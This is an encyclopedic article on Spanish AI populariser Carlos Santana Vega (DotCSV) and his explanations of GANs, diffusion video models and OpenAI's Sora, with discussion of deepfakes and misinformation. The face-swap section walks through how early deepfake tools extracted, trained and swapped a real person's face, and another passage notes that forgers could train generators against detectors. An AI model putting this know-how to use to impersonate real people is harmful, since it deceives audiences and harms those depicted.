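# Carlos Santana Vega (DotCSV) on deepfakes, synthetic media and misinformation

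## Carlos Santana Vega, his channel and the basic terms

Carlos Santana Vega (Gran Canaria, 1992) is a Spanish teacher and populariser of artificial intelligence, best known for DotCSV, a YouTube channel he started in 2017 that had more than 900,000 followers by October 2026. Some of his work concerns synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video or text that a generative model has produced or altered. A generative model learns the patterns in a set of examples and produces new examples like them. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Santana has explained two synthetic media technologies at some length. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other until one of them makes convincing fakes. The other is Sora, a system from the American company OpenAI that makes video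 from a written description.

### Career and channel

Most of what is public about his life comes from two interviews. *Carlos Santana* (Górriz, 2026), an interview for the newspaper Castellón Plaza, gives the audience figure and outlines his education. He studied computer engineering and business administration at the university in Las Palmas, then did a master's in data science at the University of Helsinki. In the other interview, published in May 2022 in Jot Down Kids, a magazine for young readers, he explained what a data scientist does with an example from football. If a club has recorded every movement its players make, along with their statistics and past matches, the data scientist uses this data to work out which plays are most likely to win.

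The channel's name is a pun on Santana's initials and .csv, a file extension that data analysts commonly use for tables. He told Jot Down Kids that he had thought of starting a YouTube channel on AI some time before but had not dared to, and that he came back to the idea in the summer of 2017, when he saw interest in the subject growing fast. The channel's profile still carries its original statement of purpose, which is to explain AI "so that you understand how the next industrial revolution works".

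Three kinds of video serve that purpose: explanations of a concept, programming tutorials and analyses of newly announced models. The first two overlap because he wants viewers to understand a technique and, if they like, build it. He recommends that complete beginners start with Scratch, a teaching language made of visual blocks, to learn how to break a problem into steps, and then learn Python, which most AI researchers use. His video on Sora is one of the analyses, and its description credits him and Diego Gonzalez with the editing. It also points to a second channel, NotCSV, and to SCENIO, a Spanish network of science communicators to which DotCSV belongs.

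He also speaks outside YouTube. He was the first guest on *Cuidado con las macros ocultas*, a podcast by the Castellón software company Cuatroochenta, about five years before the Castellón interview. On 16 September 2026 he returned for a live recording at the Universitat Jaume I to mark the company's fifteenth anniversary, and Górriz interviewed him on that occasion. That interview and the 2022 one both took place in friendly settings, so neither is a good place to look for hard questions about his work. The follower count does not measure how many people watched any particular video.

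### His work on synthetic media, by date

Only one title can be included with confidence in a dated list of his videos on synthetic media, "SORA: Análisis Completo - ¡Es un simulador de mundos!" ("Sora: complete analysis. It's a world simulator!"). Video Highlight's *SORA*, a machine-generated summary of the video, reproduces its title and the channel's own description but gives no upload date. The video cannot be older than Sora, which OpenAI presented on 15 February 2024 (The Standard CIO, *Sora de OpenAI la nueva IA que crea videos*, 2024). A somewhat later date is likely because, according to the machine summary, Santana also discusses a Google model, garbled there to "G", that generates playable games. This is very probably Genie, which Google DeepMind made public in the last week of that month.

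In the May 2022 interview, Santana described how GANs learn to make pictures and revealed that an AI had written one of his answers. The interviewer also mentioned, without giving a title or date, a video in which Santana had named language processing as the next great revolution. His most recent dated appearance is a lecture at the University of Murcia on 12 November 2026, "El futuro de la IA: más allá del hype" ("The future of AI: beyond the hype"). *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia* (2026), the university's account of the lecture, reports that more than 300 students and professionals attended. Santana took them through the recent history of AI, starting with systems that generate images, video, music and text, and urged them to separate current promises from what the technology can do.

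His career and general explanations of machine learning are therefore well documented, but his coverage of synthetic media is much less so. No title or date is confirmed for any video on generated faces, face swaps, image generators or cloned voices, although his channel has run since 2017 and may well have covered them all.

### Programmed rules and learned patterns

All synthetic media depends on machine learning. Górriz asked Santana why many people say "artificial intelligence" when they mean "machine learning". He replied that "machine learning" already sounds archaic, like "big data", which once sounded like the future and now sounds like 2016. He used "artificial intelligence" as the umbrella term for any ability of a machine to do something that people associate with intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI in which the machine acquires that ability by learning, and deep learning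 is machine learning done with neural networks. Deep learning brought about the present boom, which people have come to call "the AI revolution" even though deep learning is only one part of AI.

His example is face recognition. He said a person used to work out the logic by which we recognise a face and then program it. With machine learning, the computer learns from data which patterns define a face.

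The older method struggled because people recognise faces without effort but cannot write down how they do it, so programmers have no complete set of instructions to give the machine. A programmer might begin with a rule that a face has two dark patches at the same height, a lighter ridge between them and a horizontal line below. The rule fails on a face in profile or someone in sunglasses, and it may also match the front of a car. Each failure calls for another rule, and the rules begin to interfere with one another.

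A programmer who takes the second route collects many pictures, some with faces and some without, each labeled with the right answer. The program contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start at arbitrary values, so the program's first answers are worthless. Training then repeats one cycle. The program classifies some of the pictures, a formula turns the difference between its answers and the right ones into a single number, called the error, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

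Finding that direction takes a derivative, and Santana made a point of this to the young readers of Jot Down Kids, on the grounds that pupils seldom hear what derivatives are for. A derivative, as he put it, tells you how a quantity will change when you alter the things it depends on. If you study mathematics for one more hour a day, how much will your final mark go up? Modern AI systems, he said, use the same kind of information to modify their behaviour and improve. In symbols, if *L* is the error, *θ* one of the parameters and *η* a small number that sets the size of the step, one round of training replaces *θ* with

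*θ* − *η* · (∂*L*/∂*θ*).

Suppose the error is 0.500, and raising one parameter by 0.01 would lower it to 0.498. The derivative is then about −0.2. With *η* at 0.1, the formula raises the parameter by 0.02, and the error should fall to about 0.496. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of parameters at once in this way, without anyone programming in a description of a nose.

Santana says that this lets a machine learn "from scratch". The machine does learn the rules itself, but people still choose the examples, the design of the network and the error that training reduces. He allowed for this in other answers from 2022. He said that a system that has learned to tell dogs from cats will do that well, but should not be asked to tell dragons from dinosaurs. A system also learns whatever patterns its examples contain, including unwelcome ones. For a long time, Google's translator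 rendered "doctor" as a man and "nurse" as a woman, because the texts it had learned from mostly did the same. Santana was also careful about the word "neural". Artificial networks were inspired by the brain as aircraft were by birds, but they need not work like a brain.

In his account of how the boom began, a large collection of examples was as necessary as the neural network. He said that neural networks attracted little interest from universities or companies in the early 2010s. The researcher Fei-Fei Li and her team then assembled an enormous collection of images and held a competition to classify them, and a team using a neural network beat all the others by a wide margin.

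### From recognising to generating

A face recogniser takes in a picture and outputs a judgement about it, while a generative model outputs a picture. Santana describes the two in similar terms. In 2026 he spoke of the patterns that make a face a face, and in 2022, while explaining GANs, he spoke of the combinations of pixels that make a painting a painting. The similar wording fits because both kinds of model learn by the same sort of repeated adjustment, although they have to learn different things.

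The difference can be stated exactly in terms of probability. Write *x* for a picture and *y* for a label such as "face". A recogniser, or discriminative model, learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the label given the picture. A generative model learns, explicitly or implicitly, *p*(*x*), the probability of the picture itself among pictures of the kind it was trained on. Almost every way of filling a grid with coloured pixels looks like static, so a model trained on portraits has to concentrate its probability on the tiny share that look like portraits. It generates a picture by drawing a new sample from the distribution it has learned. *Redes Generativas Adversarias (GAN)*, a survey in Spanish (De la Torre, 2023), describes the aim of a GAN as producing new instances that resemble those of the probability distribution behind the training data. When a user types a description, the model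 instead draws from *p*(*x* | description), the distribution of pictures given those words.

Because a generative model draws from a distribution, a good one mostly makes things that were not among its examples, so it can produce a portrait of someone who has never existed. GANs are one of several families of generative model. Barriere (2026), in *Introducción y Modelos de Visión generativos*, slides for a University of Chile course, also lists autoregressive models, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, and gives some uses unrelated to deceit, such as making extra training examples where real ones are scarce. The slides also note that a generative model can fool a discriminative one, which matters a great deal for fakes because software that tries to tell real pictures from generated ones is a discriminative model.

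### Deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". It dates from 2017, the year DotCSV began, when a user of the forum site Reddit took "deepfakes" as a username. Writers have since broadened its meaning. Medrano Figueroa (2026), in a popular-science journal of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, applies it to video and audio in which AI manipulates or recreates faces, voices and scenes to make false content look real. This definition would include a fake video of an explosion with no people in it. WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2022), a briefing by an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, uses the word more narrowly, mainly for fakes of real people's faces, voices and actions.

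The narrower sense is more useful because it identifies a particular harm. A deepfake uses the likeness of a real person, who is its victim or at least its subject. A generated portrait of a person who does not exist, or a generated clip of an imaginary street, is synthetic media but not a deepfake. This is true even when a scammer puts the portrait on a false profile. The distinction also matters for Santana's work, because GANs and Sora, the two technologies he is known to have explained in detail, are general tools for generating images and video. People can make deepfakes with this kind of technology, but an explanation of how it works is not in itself a statement about deepfakes.

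Whether something is a deepfake depends on what it shows, but whether it misinforms depends on what people come to believe from it. Misinformation is false or misleading information, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. For example, a person who fabricates a clip of a minister announcing a bank closure and posts it to start a panic is spreading disinformation. A customer who believes the clip and forwards it to relatives is spreading misinformation, even though the file is identical. If a comedian makes a similar clip and plainly labels it as parody, it is still a deepfake, but it need not mislead anyone. A genuine photograph of a flood can also misinform people, without any use of AI, if it is reposted with the wrong year and city.

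Medrano Figueroa regards deepfakes as a more sophisticated and dangerous stage of disinformation than rumours and false news stories, but grants that the technology also has creative and educational uses. According to WITNESS, the danger was already pressing in 2022 for celebrities, politicians and many women around the world. WITNESS also describes in its briefing a harm that requires no fake, because a person caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is false once everyone knows that video and audio can be fabricated.

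## His explanation of GANs, and how face swaps work

In the May 2022 interview, Jot Down Kids asked Santana how someone programs an AI that learns to paint. He said there were several ways and chose to explain GANs, one of the most popular. He compared the generator, the network that makes pictures, to a thief forging banknotes, and the discriminator, the network that judges them, to a police officer trying to spot the fakes. Whenever one gets better, the other has to catch up. Santana was talking about paintings and did not mention deepfakes.

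The analogy dates from the paper that introduced GANs, *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The thief also has a precedent in *Comparative Study on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), where "a group of thieves" makes the false money.

To prepare his young readers for the analogy, Santana explained that a picture, to a computer, is a set of pixels, each represented by numbers. An AI that learns to produce the right combination of numbers could therefore produce a picture of a dog, a house or the Mona Lisa. Even a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel.

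### One round of training

The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, known as noise, into a picture, *G*(*z*). A different list gives a different picture. The discriminator, *D*, takes a picture, *x*, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is genuine, meaning it came from the training collection. Both networks begin with arbitrary parameters, so the first pictures look like static and the discriminator's first estimates are unreliable.

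In the first half of each round, *G* makes a batch of pictures from fresh noise, and the training program adds an equal number of real ones. *D* scores them all. The program has a record of which pictures are real, so it can measure *D*'s error and adjust *D*'s parameters to reduce it, as with any classifier. It doesn't change *G*'s parameters in this half.

In the second half, the program leaves *D* unchanged and has *G* make a new batch of pictures, which *D* scores. The program then works backwards through *D* to find how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and then through *G* to find which parameters would produce that change. It adjusts those parameters slightly, and the next round begins.

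In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the judge, *D*, once for every update of the forger, *G*. They decided against fully training *D* before each update of *G* because that would take far too much computation and because *D* would overfit, learning the peculiarities of the limited number of genuine pictures available. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, still thought that one step each worked best, although many other researchers recommended giving one of the networks extra steps.

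### The objective and the best possible judge

A single formula describes the contest:

min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E is the average over genuine pictures in the first term and over noise in the second. Suppose *D* gives a genuine picture 0.9 and a fake 0.2. With natural logarithms, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If *D* gave every genuine picture 1 and every fake 0, the sum would be 0, its highest possible value. If *G* improves until its fake scores 0.6, the second term becomes log 0.4 and the sum drops to about −1.02. Training adjusts *D* to raise the sum and *G* to lower it. *G* can affect only the second term, because the first involves only genuine pictures.

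For any given generator, it is possible to work out the best judge. Write *p*_data(*x*) for the density of genuine pictures at *x* and *p*_gen(*x*) for the density of generated ones. A density measures how thickly pictures cluster around a point, so it is not itself a probability. The picture *x* contributes

*p*_data(*x*) · log *D*(*x*) + *p*_gen(*x*) · log(1 − *D*(*x*))

to the sum. At the highest point of this expression, its derivative with respect to *D*(*x*) is zero, which gives

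*D*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_gen(*x*)).

If the density at a given picture is 0.6 for genuine pictures and 0.2 for fakes, the best judge outputs 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This means that if half of all the pictures it receives are fake, three out of four pictures like this one will be genuine, so the generator is making too few like it. If the densities are equal, the output is 0.5, and the judge can do no better than chance on such pictures.

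When the judge answers 0.5 for every picture, the sum equals 2 · log 0.5, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push the best judge's sum below this value, and that a generator reaches it only by reproducing the distribution of genuine pictures exactly. The proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution. Real generators are neural networks with a limited number of parameters, and Goodfellow states in the tutorial that the theoretical results do not apply to them. The evidence that GANs work comes from practice, and they sometimes fail.

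### How well the analogy fits

The story of the thief and the officer conveys the central idea that each network's progress makes the other's task harder, but it is less accurate about how the forger learns. A real forger finds out only whether a note passed, not what gave it away. In a GAN, the generator learns from the discriminator's gradients, the derivatives that show how every pixel should change to make the picture more convincing. Goodfellow therefore suggested that the discriminator can also be seen as "more like a teacher" than an adversary.

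Early in training, *D* rejects the generator's crude pictures with near certainty, which leaves almost no gradient for *G* to learn from. For example, *D* might give a fake a 0.01 probability of being real. *D* computes this probability from a raw score, and as that score rises, log(1 − *D*) changes at a rate of only 0.01, while log *D* changes at a rate of 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training *G* to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead of lowering log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))). Both methods train *G* to make pictures that *D* rates as real, but in this example the recommended one gives a gradient 99 times as large.

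Santana also simplified the role of the training pictures. He said that we give the generator many famous paintings to learn from, but in the original GAN design only the discriminator receives them. The generator learns about the paintings entirely through the discriminator's gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, since training does not copy pieces of the real pictures directly into the generator's parameters. The simplification does little harm in a children's magazine, but it could leave a reader thinking that the generator works by copying.

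Unlike a forger, who can print one good design a million times, a generator of portraits is supposed to produce all kinds of faces. Yet the contest between the networks can reward it for making the same convincing face over and over, a problem researchers call mode collapse. De la Torre lists this among the main weaknesses of GANs, together with instability, in which the parameters of both networks keep fluctuating without settling. Santana told his readers that each network becomes more and more powerful during training, which is what happens when training goes well.

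A generator that fools its own discriminator does not necessarily fool anyone else. If *D* outputs 0.5 for every image, the fakes may be perfect, or *D* may be too weak to detect their flaws. *D* is one network trained on one set of pictures, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, points out that it has no further role once training ends. An outside detector can look for clues that *D* never learned to use. PTSOCnews (2022), a Portuguese cybersecurity newsletter, described a method from the University at Buffalo that analyses tiny reflections in the eyes, and gave its success rate as 94%. Two eyes looking at the same window should both reflect it, and GANs often got this wrong. The 94% figure applies to the fakes of the time, and a forger who obtains a detector may be able to use it as an extra discriminator and train the generator until its fakes pass.

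### The face swap of 2017

A basic GAN turns noise into a face, but the user cannot choose whose face it is or what expression it has, so it is not much help for making a deepfake of a particular person. Some later GANs give the user more control. De la Torre describes one kind in which both networks also receive an input such as a label for the type of picture wanted. The face swaps that made the word "deepfake" famous in 2017 used a different design, the autoencoder.

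In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. Because the code is too short to record every pixel separately, the encoder has to find a compact description of what is in the picture.

To put a government minister's face on an actor, for example, a programmer builds one encoder and two decoders, one decoder for each person. *A Practical Tutorial for FakeApp*, Zucconi's guide to an early face-swap program, divides the work into extraction, training and creation.

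Extraction means collecting many pictures of both people, which FakeApp could get by splitting a video into frames. Two minutes of video at 25 frames a second contain 3,000 frames, so anyone who often appears on camera is an easy subject. The software then finds the face in each frame and crops the picture around it.

During training, pictures of the actor pass through the shared encoder and then through decoder A. Pictures of the minister pass through the same encoder and then through decoder B. If *a* and *b* are pictures of the two people, training minimises

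E[ |*a* − Dec_A(Enc(*a*))| ] + E[ |*b* − Dec_B(Enc(*b*))| ],

where the vertical bars stand for the total difference between two pictures, pixel by pixel. There is always a right answer to compare with, because each decoder has to reproduce the picture that went in. Nobody needs a photograph of the minister making the same expression as the actor.

The face swap depends on both people sharing one encoder. The encoder has to describe both faces in a code of limited length, so it tends to use the same numbers for what they have in common, such as the angle of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light. Decoder B only draws the minister, so it can store the minister's nose and eyebrows in its own parameters. With two separate encoders, the same smile could have two unrelated codes, and decoder B couldn't reproduce the smile from the actor's code. Even with a shared encoder,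 the formula doesn't guarantee that expression and identity will separate, and real codes aren't neatly divided into entries for the mouth and the head.

In the creation stage, the program encodes a frame of the actor and passes the code to the "wrong" decoder:

Dec_B(Enc(*a*)).

The result is the minister's face with the actor's pose and expression. The program blends it into the original frame and moves on to the next. The body, the background and the voice are still the actor's. The quality depends heavily on the pictures of the minister. If they all show the face from the front, decoder B has never learned to draw it in profile, and the swap is likely to look fake when the actor turns away.

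### Are deepfakes made with GANs?

The face-swap autoencoder is trained by comparing pixels, without a second network to judge the result, so it has no forger or police officer. It also does not start from noise. "Deepfakes are made with GANs" is therefore wrong as a general statement and about the original design in particular. General descriptions of deepfakes usually mention more than one method. In April 2022, Wikipedia's *Deepfake* named both autoencoders and GANs. The Brazilian government's data protection authority lists GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders, which add randomness to the plain autoencoder design.

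The statement is partly right because GANs can fix a weakness of autoencoders. Training that only compares pixels tends to produce blurred pictures, and Goodfellow shows why with an experiment on a computer-generated video of a turning head. A model had to predict the next frame, in which the head could be in several slightly different positions. When trained only to minimise the average squared difference between pixels, the model blended these positions, so the eyes were blurry and the ears almost vanished. Adding a discriminator made the picture sharp, because a discriminator can easily recognise a blurred blend as fake. Developers soon added discriminators to face-swap programs too, which made those programs both autoencoders and GANs.

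GANs also became known, after some years, for portraits of people who do not exist. The 2014 version worked with handwritten digits and small pictures. On a collection of faces it scored 2,057, below an older method's 2,110, on a measure that Goodfellow and colleagues considered unreliable. De la Torre describes how researchers later improved GANs by starting training with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels and adding layers to both networks until the pictures reached 1,024 by 1,024. StyleGAN, an influential later design, used the same method. By 2022, WITNESS was reporting that disinformation campaigns increasingly used portraits of non-existent people to disguise fake accounts.

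Santana told Jot Down Kids that GANs were among the most powerful tools ever developed for generating artificial images. That was reasonable in May 2022, but diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise, have since largely displaced GANs in image generation. The change had already begun when Santana gave his answer, as OpenAI had announced DALL·E 2, an image generator based on diffusion, the month before the interview appeared. In February 2023, de la Torre still credited GANs with sharper pictures than earlier generative models, but noted that diffusion models were a later exception.

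## His video on Sora, and how video generators work

After OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, Santana made a video explaining how it worked and why he thought it mattered. Sora is a diffusion model that could turn a written description into as much as a minute of video. The channel's description of his video calls it an extremely powerful video generator and also one more piece on the way to more powerful AI, because of what it implies for learning world models. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions. In what appears to be a fragment of the subtitles, Santana urges viewers not to think of Sora as only a video generator, since it is "something much broader". Video Highlight's machine summary outlines the rest of his argument but doesn't give his wording.

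### Cutting a video into patches

Santana starts with how Sora's training breaks videos into small pieces, which he likens to the training of an AI that writes text. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on Sora, makes the same comparison. It explains that language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and that Sora works on patches.

A minute of high-definition video at 30 frames a second contains about 11 billion numbers, too many to handle directly. OpenAI therefore trained an encoder and a decoder, as in an autoencoder, and Sora works on the compressed video between them. Sora cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. A photograph counts as a video with one frame, so the same model can learn from both.

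Earlier systems usually cropped and trimmed their training videos to a standard length and size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. OpenAI kept the original shapes and lengths. It also trained a version of the model on square crops for comparison, and that version sometimes left the subject partly out of the frame.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training a diffusion model begins by spoiling good examples. The standard formula for adding noise to a number is

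*x_t* = √*ᾱ* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*) · *ε*,

where *x*₀ is the original number, *ε* is random noise drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and *x_t* is the noisy result. The value of *ᾱ* sets how much of the original survives. At 1 the original is intact, and at 0 there is only noise.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. If *ᾱ* is 0.64 and the noise happens to be −1, the result is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · (−1) = −0.2, so a fairly light pixel becomes a fairly dark one. Sora's training uses the same kind of arithmetic to add noise to the compressed numbers rather than to pixels.

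The network receives the noisy patches and a caption, and must output the clean patches. The training program then corrects the network's parameters, as it would for a face recogniser. Training is steadier for a diffusion model than for a GAN's generator, because the diffusion model always has a fixed right answer, while the generator learns from a second network that keeps changing.

To make a new video, the program first fills a grid with pure noise. The grid's shape determines whether the video is wide, tall or square. The program then runs the network on the grid repeatedly, each time moving only part of the way towards the network's latest estimate. It needs several steps because pure noise is compatible with countless different videos, so a single estimate would be as blurred as the turning head in Goodfellow's experiment.

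Suppose the network estimates that the noisy pixel at −0.2 has a clean value of 0.4. The noise must then be (−0.2 − 0.8 · 0.4)/0.6, or about −0.87. In one common method, the program puts the clean value and the noise back into the formula with a higher *ᾱ*, say 0.81, which gives 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.44 · (−0.87), or about −0.02. The pixel has moved part of the way from −0.2 to 0.4. As the other pixels move too, the picture becomes less ambiguous and the next estimate can be sharper.

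The captions connect the picture to the user's words. OpenAI trained a separate model to write highly detailed captions for all the training videos. When a user typed a short request, a GPT language model expanded it into a longer description in a similar style before Sora received it.

### Transformers and computing power

According to the summary, Santana then explains why the network that removes the noise is a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Earlier diffusion models mostly used convolutional networks, which process a picture through small windows and combine the results. In a transformer, any patch can draw information directly from any other. When a dog walks behind a post and reappears two seconds later, the patches from before and after the gap can help determine each other. *A criar vídeo a partir de texto*, the Portuguese version of OpenAI's launch page, says Sora can keep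 an object the same while it is hidden because the model handles many frames at once.

The drawback is that the computation needed grows faster than the length of the clip. A standard transformer compares every patch with every other, so a clip twice as long, with twice as many patches, has four times as many pairs to compare.

Santana also stresses that diffusion transformers improve as they grow, which suits OpenAI's preference for training with enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI's technical report shows the same scenes, generated from the same starting noise, at successive stages of training. The later versions are clearly better, which is good evidence that more training helped. But the report doesn't measure the improvement and leaves out the details of the model, so an outsider couldn't use it to work out how much further the trend would go.

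### Animating a photograph and altering a clip

A model that can restore noisy patches does not need to start with noise everywhere. Santana goes through several uses of this, all of which OpenAI had demonstrated:

- To animate a photograph, the program keeps it as the first frame and fills the later frames with noise. The model then generates a continuation that fits the picture.
- To extend a clip, the program keeps some of its frames and generates those before or after them. OpenAI made three videos with different beginnings that all lead to the same ending.
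- To restyle a scene, the program adds a moderate amount of noise to the whole clip and removes it again under a new description. At an *ᾱ* of 0.64 the original still has a weight of 0.8, so the layout tends to survive while textures and colours change. At 0.04 its weight is only 0.2, and much more of the scene is open to change.

Sora could also join two unrelated clips. In the example Santana picked, a drone flying over the Colosseum turns into a butterfly under water.

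These editing functions are more useful to a forger than generation from text alone. The face swap of 2017 needed many pictures of the victim and footage of an actor. With a model like Sora, a forger may need only one photograph of the victim and a sentence describing the action. The forger can also start with several seconds of genuine footage and have the model extend it. The mathematics is the same for an invented face and a real one, so any protection has to come from rules around the model. In 2024 OpenAI planned to reject requests for celebrities' likenesses, check the frames of every video and build a detector for Sora's output.

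### The case for a world model

To show what a world model is good for, Santana describes looking for a lost object. A person works out where it might be by imagining what could have happened to it, which Santana considers intelligent behaviour. A chatbot or a robot would benefit from the same ability. As evidence that Sora had acquired part of this ability, he points to skills that nobody had trained directly. He compares them to the abilities that appeared between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models whose basic training was to predict the next piece of text.

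His strongest example is that when the camera moves in a Sora video, people and objects shift as they would in a three-dimensional scene. Santana points out that one can even process the footage with NeRF or Gaussian splatting, techniques that reconstruct a scene in 3D from pictures taken from different viewpoints. The reconstruction works only if the positions of things are consistent across frames, so it is a much stricter check than a viewer's impression. But it tests geometry, and a model could get the shape of a room right without modeling what happens when a glass falls off the table.

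He also argues that Sora keeps things consistent over time. Earlier generators did this partly by showing very little movement, whereas Sora could preserve a character through movement and interaction. OpenAI was slightly more cautious, writing that its model did this "often, though not always". Santana also points to Sora's reflections, fabrics and fluids, but concedes that it makes mistakes, such as muddling a person's legs in mid-stride or losing track of an object.

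OpenAI's own examples show Sora both succeeding and failing at cause and effect. The technical report mentions a man who eats a burger and leaves bite marks, but according to the launch page, a biscuit may show no bite mark after someone bites it. In another clip, archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that doesn't behave like a rigid object. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a commentary on Sora's launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an error in a video of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee, where the rim of the cup goes out of shot and later emerges from the waves. At the time, only safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers had access to Sora. Everyone else had to judge it mainly from clips OpenAI had selected, which could show what the model was able to do but not how often it failed.

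The Minecraft example comes closest to simulation. Given a caption that mentioned the game, Sora produced footage of a player moving through a landscape that responded plausibly. But Sora also controlled the player, so nobody could press a key and check the result. The clip is therefore weak evidence that Sora's world model captures the effects of actions. It is also unclear how much Minecraft footage was in the training data, so it is hard to tell general understanding from familiarity with the game.

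### LeCun's objection

According to the summary, Santana also presents the opposing view of Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who argued that a realistic video is not enough to show that a system models the world, and that interaction is crucial. Magic tricks illustrate a similar point, because they can convincingly show a process that isn't taking place.

LeCun also objected on grounds of efficiency. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes him as saying that generating pixels for this purpose is "wasteful and doomed to failure". Text consists of a limited number of symbols, so a model can give each possible next symbol a probability. Video is continuous and has far more possible continuations. If a car drives past a tree, a planner needs to predict where the car will be, but a model that generates the whole picture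 must also determine the position of every leaf. LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, hides parts of a video and predicts an abstract description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels.

Diffusion partly answers the worry about uncertainty, because the model can generate one possible future at a time instead of averaging or listing them all. Sora produced sharp videos this way. It also works on compressed numbers rather than raw pixels, but its decoder has to recover a detailed picture from them, so they must still contain much of the detail that LeCun considers irrelevant. His criticism that this approach is wasteful therefore holds up better than his prediction that it would fail, at least when the aim is to make video. Planning requires a system that predicts the results of actions correctly, and footage chosen for its looks cannot show whether a system does that.

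Santana seems to have anticipated this argument, because he went on to discuss Google's model that generates playable games. That model lets a user choose the actions, which the Minecraft clip did not. His more modest claim, that Sora was a step towards world models, is easier to defend than the "world simulator" of his title. Sora had learned a good deal about how scenes look as they change, but it was unreliable on why they change.

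### What became of Sora

When OpenAI first opened Sora to the public, it left out the European Economic Area, and so Spain, according to its post *Sora is here*. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, with better physics and with speech and sound effects that matched the picture. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", an earlier stage than Santana's comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3 might suggest.

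The accompanying app, a social network for generated clips, went viral and, as AP (2026) reported, caused alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date when outside developers would lose access. Sora 2 Pro had by then fallen to 19th place in one text-to-video ranking, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

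Although OpenAI was discontinuing the Sora app, a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that the team would keep working on world simulation to advance robotics. This fits Santana's view that video generation was only part of Sora's purpose, though it does not show that the research will succeed. The video model may also return. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was discussing the model's future with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup's founders include the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, adds that the two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive the model's parameters.

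### The video models that lead now

No single model leads every ranking in late 2026. Google's Gemini Omni Flash is first at animating images without sound in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, with 1,368 points to 1,356 for MiniMax H3, the highest-ranked model with public parameters. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, calculated from blind votes between pairs of videos. A 12-point lead means that voters should prefer Google's video only about 52% of the time. The order also changes quickly. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 topped Arena's text-to-video and image-to-video rankings earlier in the year, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports, but was sixth in the Arena video ranking that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) published in mid-November.

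Votes of this kind measure which video people like better, so a high rating is not evidence of a world model. A ranking can also penalise models for restrictions on what they generate. In October, MiniMax H3 came first in the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE with 71.46 points, ahead of Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.38. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explains that several models, including Google's, scored zero on tasks they could not complete because of content checks, clip length limits or restrictions on showing real people.

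Santana's explanation of diffusion has stayed relevant longer than Sora has, because other video generators use the same method. Activant Capital, an investment firm, lists Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance and Runway's Gen-4.5 as diffusion models. It names one exception, xAI's Grok Imagine, which generates a video piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

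## An interview answer written by AI, and the risk of deception

Language models also produce synthetic media, and in May 2022 Santana included an AI-written answer in an interview with Jot Down Kids. When asked why he expected the next great revolution to come from language processing, he said that everyone communicates through language and that machines were learning to understand and generate it. He predicted that people would be able to edit a video by telling the software to cut ten seconds or turn up the third track, and that machines would write text indistinguishable from a human's. He then invited readers to look again at question three and say whether they had noticed that an AI wrote the answer.

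Santana said the AI-written answer was in italics, but the plain-text version of the interview has lost them, so the answer can only be identified by counting the questions. The third question is whether we already live surrounded by AI. The answer begins "Exactly" and names Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Google Translate. It adds that AI chooses what people see on Spotify, Netflix and YouTube, lists medicine, transport, agriculture and the economy as fields that use it, and ends by predicting that this will continue.

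A reader might suspect nothing, because the question already contained most of the answer, the reply needed no facts about Santana's life, and his name was at the top of the interview. One possible clue is the mention of Google Now, which Google had replaced with Google Assistant several years before. A model trained on older text could easily make that mistake, but so could a person.

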